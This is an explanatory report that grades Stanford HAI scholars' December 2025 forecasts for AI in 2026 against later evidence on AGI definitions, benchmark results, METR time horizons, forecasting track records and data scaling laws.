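# Stanford HAI's forecast that AI would face a test of its usefulness in 2026, and how it turned out

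## What Stanford's scholars forecast for 2026

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) is a research institute that launched in 2019. According to its *About* page, it draws on faculty and students from all seven of Stanford University's schools, including law, medicine and engineering. Its guiding idea is that AI should augment people rather than replace them. On December 15, 2025, HAI published an article ("the outlook") in which eight Stanford scholars said what they expected of AI in 2026.

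For the outlook, Shana Lynch, HAI's head of content and associate director of communications, interviewed eight scholars and wrote a short introduction to their answers. All eight work at Stanford, so they are not a representative sample of the field. None of them attached a probability to a forecast or gave a figure such as a share of firms or a sum of money.

The common theme, according to *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (Lynch, 2025), was that after several years of fast growth and heavy investment by companies, 2026 "may mark the moment" when it becomes clear how useful AI really is. Lynch wrote that an era of AI "evangelism", meaning promotion, was giving way to one of evaluation. People had been asking whether AI could do a thing at all, and the question now was "How well, at what cost, and for whom?"

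That question depends on the distinction between capability and utility. Capability is what an AI system can do when somebody tests it. Utility is the value that people and organisations get from using the system, after its costs. A program that drafts a contract in a minute is clearly capable, but its utility depends on how long a lawyer spends checking the draft. Evaluation means measuring how well a system does a stated job, at what cost and with what errors. One common tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. A high benchmark score is evidence of capability, but it may be weak evidence of utility if the tasks are unlike real work.

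Headline writers soon dropped the "may", though none of the eight scholars had forecast that the hype would end in 2026. Stanford Law School's *Stanford AI Experts Say the Hype Ends in 2026* (2025) records that the business magazine Inc. ran an article under that headline on December 16, adding that ROI (return on investment) "Will Get Real". Forbes followed on December 23 with "AI Reality Check Imminent", listed in Stanford HAI's *All Work Published on Economy, Markets*. The theme continued in late January, when Lynch reported from the Davos meeting that world leaders had "focused on ROI over hype", according to the summary on Stanford HAI's *Shana Lynch* page.

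### The eight scholars and their forecasts

A few terms recur in the forecasts. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. LLMs are the basis of chatbots and of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. Foundation models are a wider class of large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In medicine, for example, the data may be scans or protein sequences rather than text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. "AI sovereignty" is defined even more loosely. It can mean that a country builds its own LLM, or that it runs someone else's on its own chips to keep its data within its borders.

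The table sorts each scholar's statements by how firmly they were worded. A claim counts as checkable if the scholar said something would happen and an outsider could check whether it did. Hedged claims use "may", "could" or "seems", or lack a date. Wishes are statements about what ought to happen.

| Scholar and field | Checkable claims | Hedged claims | Wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Landay, computer science | No AGI; AI sovereignty gains "huge steam"; data-centre investment continues; more companies say AI has not raised productivity, except in areas like programming and call centres; many failed projects; more work on small, well-chosen datasets; new interfaces, at least in preview; AI video takes off; more copyright trouble | AI investment looks like a bubble; usable training data may have peaked; AI companies probably tour other countries | – |
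| Russ Altman, bioengineering and medicine | More study of the inner workings of neural networks used in science; first methods for judging AI systems in hospitals | An answer on the best way to combine several types of data in one biomedical model | The methods reach hospitals with less money and expertise |
| Julian Nyarko, law | Standard tests of legal AI become a basic requirement; AI takes on harder legal work | Firms and courts ask about quality and risk; more attention to gains in real workflows; new benchmarks steer development | – |
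| Angèle Christin, communication | More realism about AI | Moderate effects in many cases; the bubble might not grow much | More fine-grained studies of what AI can and cannot do |
| Curtis Langlotz, radiology | New foundation models make medical AI more accurate and help to diagnose rare diseases | A "ChatGPT moment" for AI in medicine, "soon" | – |
| Erik Brynjolfsson, economics | Dashboards track AI's effects on work, with monthly updates; executives check them daily; policymakers act on them | – | – |
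| Nigam Shah, medicine and data science | Developers bypass health systems with free apps; more models that forecast illness; more tools for patients; benchmarking struggles to keep up | – | Patients know what the AI's help is based on |
| Diyi Yang, computer science | – | – | AI designed for people's long-term benefit rather than short-term engagement |

The sorting involves some judgement. Christin's "more realism", for instance, is a forecast about mood, and it only just counts as checkable. Langlotz's "soon" could fall in 2027 without making the forecast wrong. Yang did not really forecast anything. Brynjolfsson, on the other hand, left almost no way out: executives "will" consult measures of AI exposure every day alongside their revenue figures. (AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up.)

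Landay made about ten forecasts, far more than anyone else. Someone who makes that many will usually get a few right, so the correct ones mean little unless the wrong ones are counted too.

Lynch wrote that the eight "converge on a striking theme", but they agreed less than that suggests. Nyarko and Brynjolfsson forecast a turn to measurement, and Altman forecast the same for hospitals. Langlotz mainly forecast a jump in capability, which tends to produce more excitement. Shah's forecast comes close to contradicting the theme. Shah thought that AI developers would get frustrated with health systems' slow decisions and go straight to users, while researchers' ability to keep up through good benchmarking would be "stretched thin". If that is right, some medical AI will reach users without being evaluated first.

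### Rules for judging the forecasts

Each forecast gets one of four verdicts: it came true, it partly came true, it did not come true, or it cannot be judged. The evidence runs to early December 2026, so it does not cover the last few weeks of the year. Wishes get no verdict, though it is still worth asking whether anyone acted on them.

This report judges each forecast by what the scholar said in December 2025, not by a headline or a kinder reading made with hindsight. Landay forecast that more companies would *say* that AI had not yet shown productivity increases. That can come true even if AI raised productivity a good deal, because the forecast is about what companies report. Hedges count as part of the wording too. Stanford Report's *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (2025) has the same "could" and "might" in Nyarko's part as HAI's version, so it would be unfair to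 mark Nyarko down for a promise Nyarko never made. But a forecast that something "might" happen deserves little credit, since it is compatible with almost any outcome.

Each condition in a forecast also counts, and Brynjolfsson's has at least five. The dashboards had to work at the level of tasks and occupations, draw on payroll, platform and usage data, and appear monthly. Executives had to read them daily, and policymakers had to use them to target training and safety nets. If a dashboard met the technical conditions but no executive opened it, the forecast would be partly true.

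Landay's expectation that investment in data centres would continue was a fairly safe bet, somewhat like predicting in November that it will snow in Chicago before spring. By Landay's own account, 2025 had already brought huge projects in places such as the United Arab Emirates and South Korea. Such projects are capital expenditure, the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, and plans on that scale rarely finish within a year. The forecast can still get the verdict "came true", but it tells us little about Landay's foresight.

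Then there are forecasters who can bring about what they forecast. Imagine that the manager of a town's bus company predicts a night bus by summer, and in May puts one on the timetable. The prediction was correct, but it was really a plan. Several of the Stanford scholars were in something like this position:

- Brynjolfsson directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which had already worked with the payroll company ADP on a study of young workers in exposed occupations.
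- Altman forecast methods for judging hospital AI, and named Shah as one of the leaders of that very work at Stanford.
- Landay mentioned that HAI had a project under way to sort out the meanings of AI sovereignty.

HAI as a whole has a stake in the forecast that measuring AI would matter more, because it does such measurement itself. It publishes an annual report of AI statistics, and in 2022 its Center for Research on Foundation Models launched HELM, a project to evaluate language models. This stake doesn't suggest the forecast is wrong, since people who work on something often see it coming first. But a dashboard or test built elsewhere is stronger evidence for the forecast than one built at Stanford.

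### What others expected

Many others made similar predictions that winter. *Predictions 2026*, by the technology advisory firm Forrester, opened with the claim that every bubble bursts and that AI would trade "its tiara for a hard hat". Only 15% of the AI decision-makers it cited had seen AI increase their organisation's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) over the previous 12 months. Fewer than a third could tie the value of AI to changes in profit and loss. Forrester therefore predicted that chief executives would bring finance chiefs into more AI decisions, and that companies would delay 25% of their planned AI spending until 2027. It also forecast that 30% of large companies would make AI training compulsory.

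These forecasts include numbers, unlike Stanford's, which in principle makes them easier to prove wrong. But an outsider would need to see many companies' budgets to check whether a quarter of planned spending had been delayed. Forrester was also blunter about the bubble than Christin, who expected it to stop growing much but not necessarily to pop.

At the University of California, Berkeley, Jason Pohl asked eleven experts to describe, in about 100 words each, the developments they would be watching in 2026. Most raised concerns or things to look out for, and only a few made forecasts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that many observers expected the AI bubble to burst, with severe economic damage, because revenues were underwhelming and LLMs seemed to have reached a plateau. He argued that avoiding this would take breakthroughs that brought AI close to AGI, and that developers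 had no convincing proposal for controlling such systems. Hany Farid, who studies digital media, was firmer, predicting that deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video made with AI) would become routine and cheap. The psychologist Alison Gopnik expected people to realise that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in humans. Her view goes further than Landay's forecast that AGI would not arrive within the year.

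Journalists had also taken up this theme when looking back on 2025. MIT Technology Review called it "a year of reckoning" after companies had presented one product launch after another as a breakthrough. The article was part of a package of stories called "Hype Correction". On the package's Online Journalism Awards page, the magazine said it had coined the term for the resetting of expectations around AI, at a time when some people had begun to ask whether the technology was making life meaningfully better.

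So the outlook's theme was not bold for December 2025. The agreement adds little weight to it, because these people were reading the same news about the same companies and could all have made the same mistake.

HAI had made some of these forecasts a year earlier. *Predictions for AI in 2025*, published on December 23, 2024, collected forecasts from seven scholars, four of whom (Landay, Altman, Shah and Yang) contributed again for 2026. The main trend it predicted was AI agents working together in teams. But Shah already expected developers to come under pressure to "define and verify" the benefits of their products, and Dorottya Demszky, who works on education, expected more scepticism and more interest in evidence of what helps students learn. Landay thought large models were improving slowly and would need a major breakthrough in their design to do much better, and already used the word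 "asymptoting", which describes a curve that flattens as it nears a limit.

Pressure to prove AI's worth may be a real trend that takes more than a year to show, so repeating the forecast does not necessarily count against it. But a forecast repeated every December will eventually look right. Shah, at least, changed position. For 2025, Shah predicted that shared and transparent benchmarking "will become mainstream" in health care, and for 2026, that benchmarking would have trouble keeping pace with the technology.

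HAI has since published two large reports that bear on the forecasts. The first is the April 2026 edition of the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI begun in 2017. Lynch (2026) summed it up in *Inside the AI Index* by saying that AI's capabilities were advancing quickly, while the ability to measure and manage them was advancing less quickly. The second is the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published in November 2026. AI100 is based at HAI and convenes a new panel of experts every five years to review the field.

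One of that report's main points is that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be today (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The panel's chair, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, presented the findings at Stanford on November 18, with Altman as moderator. The talk addressed why the field's own insiders had underestimated how far AI would get through scaling, which means training with ever more data and computing power (Stanford HAI, 2026, *AI100*). The eight scholars of the outlook are insiders too, and Landay had twice forecast that this kind of progress was levelling off.

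## No artificial general intelligence in 2026

Landay's "biggest prediction" in the interview with Lynch was that there would be no AGI in 2026. Landay did not define the term, and by September this made the forecast hard to check, because a senior figure at OpenAI was calling one of the company's models AGI and critics were disputing it.

Many people shared Landay's view. In a list of predictions for 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus ruled out AGI in both 2026 and 2027. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun disagreed with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who thought their models were about to rival human intelligence. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just told an audience at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. Sam Altman of OpenAI had gone further, saying that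 we were already beginning to slip past human-level AGI. They probably don't all mean the same thing by AGI, since Altman thought we were already passing it and others thought it was years away.

### Four definitions of AGI

The most exact definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and successful forecasters who answer questions about AI every month. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

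- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Because of the word "every", a system that beat the best lawyers and accountants but made a poor archivist would fail.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI more loosely, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a wording quoted by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The charter gives no percentile or price. It also doesn't exclude physical work, so on a strict reading the system would need robots.

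The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI by learning rather than work. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that knew every profession from its training data but learned new things slowly would not qualify.

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. The lowest, "Emerging", means matching unskilled people at non-physical tasks, and the highest, "Superhuman", means outperforming all skilled people. ChatGPT already counts as "Emerging AGI" on this scale. Landay can hardly have meant that level, because his forecast would then have been false when he made it.

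### What AI could do by the end of the year

The clearest jump came in mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI, the research group behind it, put the best score at 40.7% at the end of 2025. By September 2026 it had reached 94%, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That month OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also solved the last remaining problem in the benchmark's hardest, research-level tier. Epoch now considers that tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate strong models, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位. Each problem in the tier has been solved at least once by some AI, but not necessarily all by the same model.

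*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) describes Epoch's replacement, a set of 68 significant questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

By then AI had also started to solve famous open problems. In September 2026, according to Todd, it seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. In October OpenAI released 722 research papers with AI-created solutions, which led Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, to compare mathematicians' anxiety with what software engineers had felt for months. The papers contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day over a sign error, according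 to Retraction Watch (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), noted that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, so it made reported progress on roughly one in eleven, which is a very high rate for open research problems.

A smaller test gives a better idea of reliability, because its organisers chose the problems in advance. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems, 24 hours and no human help, and thirty expert reviewers graded the anonymised answers. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra, the model ProofCouncil is built on, solved seven by itself for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, solved none.

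**ARC-AGI-3** is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and stores what the model needs to remember.

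With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The "provider adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to fit its context window. The difference in scores was largest at lower reasoning settings. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the adapter. The adapter runs also cost less, under $20,000 compared with $26,000 or more, because the model needed fewer moves.

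Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) goes too far in its title. A harness cannot play a game without a model, and human players don't have to forget their reasoning after each move. However, a setup adapted to one company's models is a poor way to rank them against others. In November the newer GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again with the adapter, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the same harness.

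Small teams made progress too. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition, scoring 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline.

**Time horizons.** METR measures how long a task an AI model can manage, where "long" refers to the time a human needs. METR first has skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

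p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t = h the chance is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h divided by 4^(1/b), which would be a quarter of the 50% horizon if b were 1. Horizons are measured in human time, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish or fail a five-hour task in ten minutes.

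At the start of 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). In January the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of its tasks were hard enough to make the model fail.

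METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year. Starting from just under five hours, it would reach roughly 48 hours, which is reasonably close to a working week even though the tasks had changed.

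*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

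### What AI still did badly

In most of these successes, a computer can check the answer. Companies train the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success, so there must be a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A computer can check a proof or a program quickly and easily, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that there may not have been the same speedup on tasks that are harder to check.

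METR's November update included some tasks of this other kind. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said much more work was needed to understand this fully.

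Results were similar for ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's general capabilities index. One research organisation is a small sample, but one would expect AI to do well at this kind of computer-based work.

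In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside the companies. Naam estimated that the best models of September 1 should have an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours if the trend held. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

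Part of that gap comes from how it was calculated. Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from Epoch's index; METR did not measure it. When Naam compared each company's figure with the estimate for the same model, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Critics have also suggested that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make any worker look bad. Still, only a very large error could explain a gap of more than thirty times, and its direction agrees with what METR and Epoch found.

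Even in mathematics, the models were better at finding proofs than at writing them up. First Proof's reviewers judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. A third of the answers from ProofCouncil, the best system, received negative average scores for exposition.

### Whether AGI had arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the best-known person to say that AGI had arrived, a claim he made about GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's announcement of the model had highlighted its score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed by the model, particularly by its habit of writing down compact symbolic descriptions of how a game works. But he replied that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI, "despite the name of the task", and expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.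 The METR and Epoch results in November confirmed that expectation.

ARC Prize's definition gives Brockman the best case. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, so it met the efficiency condition within these games. However, the definition requires such efficiency for any skill, and the foundation says its benchmarks measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, so passing one shows that the gap has narrowed in one area. Models were also only beginning to catch up with people at learning from practice. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou found that three of the newest models were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs in a board-game test, and that they improved almost as much as people do.

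The standard in OpenAI's charter is harder to apply, because nobody has tested a model on "most economically valuable work", and perhaps nobody could. EconoTimes (2026), in an October article on GPT-6 Astra's two scores, left open whether the model met that standard and noted that OpenAI had reported no result for it on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. Indirect evidence suggests that no model has met the standard. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, a field where AI companies have a strong incentive to make their models good.

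By LEAP's definition, artificial general intelligence fairly clearly did not arrive in 2026. Falling short in a single occupation is enough to fail, and the models did not match an ordinary employee at Epoch, let alone one in the top tenth. The obstacle is probably breadth rather than price, since the models easily meet the cost requirement in the areas where they do well. Seven research-level proofs cost $36, far less than a mathematician would.

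The forecast came true under any definition of AGI that requires skilled performance across most kinds of work. Someone who counts only puzzles, code and mathematics could reasonably disagree, though their case would have been much weaker in December 2025. Landay deserves modest credit, because ruling out AGI within twelve months was the common view and would have proved correct at almost any speed of progress except the very fastest.

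### Did everyone expect too little?

In an October 2026 article, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and argued that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and Todd reckoned that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months was enough to correct for this.

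Some forecasts of AI progress were far too low. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium problems was about 2054. Todd, who is more optimistic about AI progress than most, gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. He also forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Forecasters underestimated sales as well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

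The choice of questions explains part of the pattern. Todd mostly used questions from the LEAP panel and Todd's own earlier estimates. A forecasting panel needs questions with numerical answers, which favours benchmarks, and benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can mark. Those are the tasks on which AI improved fastest. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts on the panel landed inside the stated range, and the two misses were on FrontierMath, which tests mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests programming. Todd traces many of the overall misses to a single mistake, doubting that the faster trend since 2024 would last.

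Other scorecards are more mixed. Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median was mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The one clear failure was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where forecasters were 20 points too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. The pattern in Todd's results had also appeared in an earlier contest. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated it on most other indicators, though less so on economic ones.

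Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale like degrees Celsius, on which each unit always means the same amount. The scores alone can't show whether a rise from 40% to 94% on FrontierMath reflects a huge improvement or a modest one that happened to carry models past the difficulty of most of the problems.

So Todd is right about mathematics, programming and revenue, but the evidence doesn't support a claim as broad as "almost everyone underestimated it". Even if almost everyone had underestimated AI's capability in general, that would be little evidence of its utility. A model can beat every forecast on a mathematics benchmark and still be no use to an insurer whose staff decide which claims look odd. Revenue is a closer measure of utility because customers are paying, but some of them may be paying to experiment. The forecasters did well on effects across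 the whole economy. Most of them, like Todd, had expected no large change in output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared.

### When AGI might come

Forecasts of AGI's arrival still differ by decades. One of the earliest dates comes from *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), a yearly review in which the investor Nathan Benaich makes predictions and grades those from the previous year. The last of its nine new predictions is "AGI 2027". Two other forecasts of AGI's arrival came in November, from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* and from the researcher Ege Erdil in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

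| Forecaster | What is supposed to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Benaich, October 2026 | AGI, without a definition | 2027 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | Median of 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
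| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Benaich's prediction has the same weakness as Landay's. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it without a definition of AGI. Benaich does at least grade past predictions publicly and strictly. Of the ten from the year before, Benaich judged that two came true, five partly did and three did not.

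The LEAP median date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert gives an 80% chance. On that assumption, the experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at 25%, so their overall chance is about 20%. This figure is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate answers. Many of the experts take an early arrival seriously even though their median date is far off.

Patel and Erdil mainly disagree about how much to infer from the past year. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but changed that view largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Some evidence suggests that this process has begun. A heavily redacted METR study in November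 suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. But if models remain poor at choosing what to work on, faster programming and better proofs may not be enough to cause an explosion.

LEAP's panel answered between April 20 and May 11, before the autumn's mathematics results. During those weeks, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel's experts expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of December.

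## Running short of data, and smaller models

Landay's other forecast about the technology itself was "asymptoting", the flattening curve already predicted for 2025. Landay told Lynch that the world seemed to have reached "some amount of peak data", because good text was running out and much of what remained was poor. Landay therefore expected much more work on small, carefully chosen datasets and on models that perform well with less data, and said that some smaller models were already better than the huge ones. In Pohl's survey, Stuart Russell agreed about the plateau and thought that LLMs face clear theoretical limits on how efficiently they can learn even simple concepts.

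The predictions that AI's improvement would level off and that developers would switch to smaller datasets need separate verdicts, since either could come true without the other.

### Why extra data helps less and less

Developers build an LLM in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Later training, including reinforcement learning, turns the model into an assistant.

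The standard measure of pretraining is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is the loss for that word. The loss for a test text is the average over all its tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

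In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they found that a short formula, known as a scaling law, fitted the results well:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the model's loss on new text.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
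- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from their results. The exponents a and b set how fast the loss falls as the model and the data grow.

This formula produces Landay's asymptote if D stops growing. The data term B/D^b then stays fixed, and a larger model shrinks only the model-size term. The loss therefore can't fall below E + B/D^b, however much a company spends on making the model larger.

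Returns diminish long before the data runs out. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated b at 0.28, so doubling the data multiplies the data term by 2^(-0.28), or 0.82, a cut of about 18%. If the term starts at 1, the first doubling removes 0.18. Removing another 0.18 takes a total of almost 5 times the original data, a third such cut 15 times, a fourth 79 times and a fifth about 2,000 times.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later refitted the formula and put b at about 0.37. With that value, doubling the data cuts the data term by 22%. Halving the term takes about 7 times the data instead of 12, so returns still diminish, but less sharply.

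The formula also explains how a smaller model can beat a larger one. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its successor Chinchilla did better with about the same amount of computation, using 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the original constants, the two terms add up to 0.30 for Gopher (0.05 for size and 0.25 for data) and 0.25 for Chinchilla (0.08 and 0.16).

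Chinchilla's result is awkward for Landay's prediction because the model performed better by using nearly five times as much data. Shrinking both the model and the dataset worsens both the model-size and data terms in Chinchilla's scaling law, unless the data is good enough to change the law's constants.

### How close the limit was

Epoch AI has projected that, under certain assumptions, developers will exhaust the stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, cites this range and notes that some leading researchers think the good text has already run out. The largest training sets contain tens of trillions of tokens, so it would be hard to find enough text to double them even once more.

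The chapter cites an estimate by the firm Graphite that AI has generated just over half of newly published online content since January 2025. Companies have also started paying for text. Amazon, for instance, signed a licence with the New York Times in May 2025. Such deals are consistent with a shortage of data, though companies also buy licences to avoid lawsuits.

### Ways round the limit

The formula describes pretraining on a given kind of data, so a company can improve its models by using better pretraining data or by using methods that don't affect the loss.

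Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers needs a supply of problems rather than text. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reported that more computation improved performance, as in pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 started from about the same pretraining loss, yet o3 reached a capability score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The method is weaker on open-ended tasks, such as METR's, where a computer cannot mark the answer.

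**More computation at answer time** lets a model write out long chains of reasoning before it replies. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks this has probably sped up progress in general capability. Tillman distinguishes methods that stop helping once computation per task exceeds the amount used in training from newer methods that keep helping past that point. AI companies are still learning to use the newer methods, so these may bring further gains. However, a company pays for the extra computation on every hard question, whereas it pays for pretraining once.

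**Synthetic data**, which AI systems generate, has a mixed record. Early research found that models could get much worse when synthetic text replaced real text, but later work found that keeping some real text prevents this. According to Stanford HAI, mixing the two can make pretraining five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data. So synthetic data can save computation, but nobody has shown that it can replace the missing human text. It works better after pretraining, for example to teach models to reason or handle long documents.

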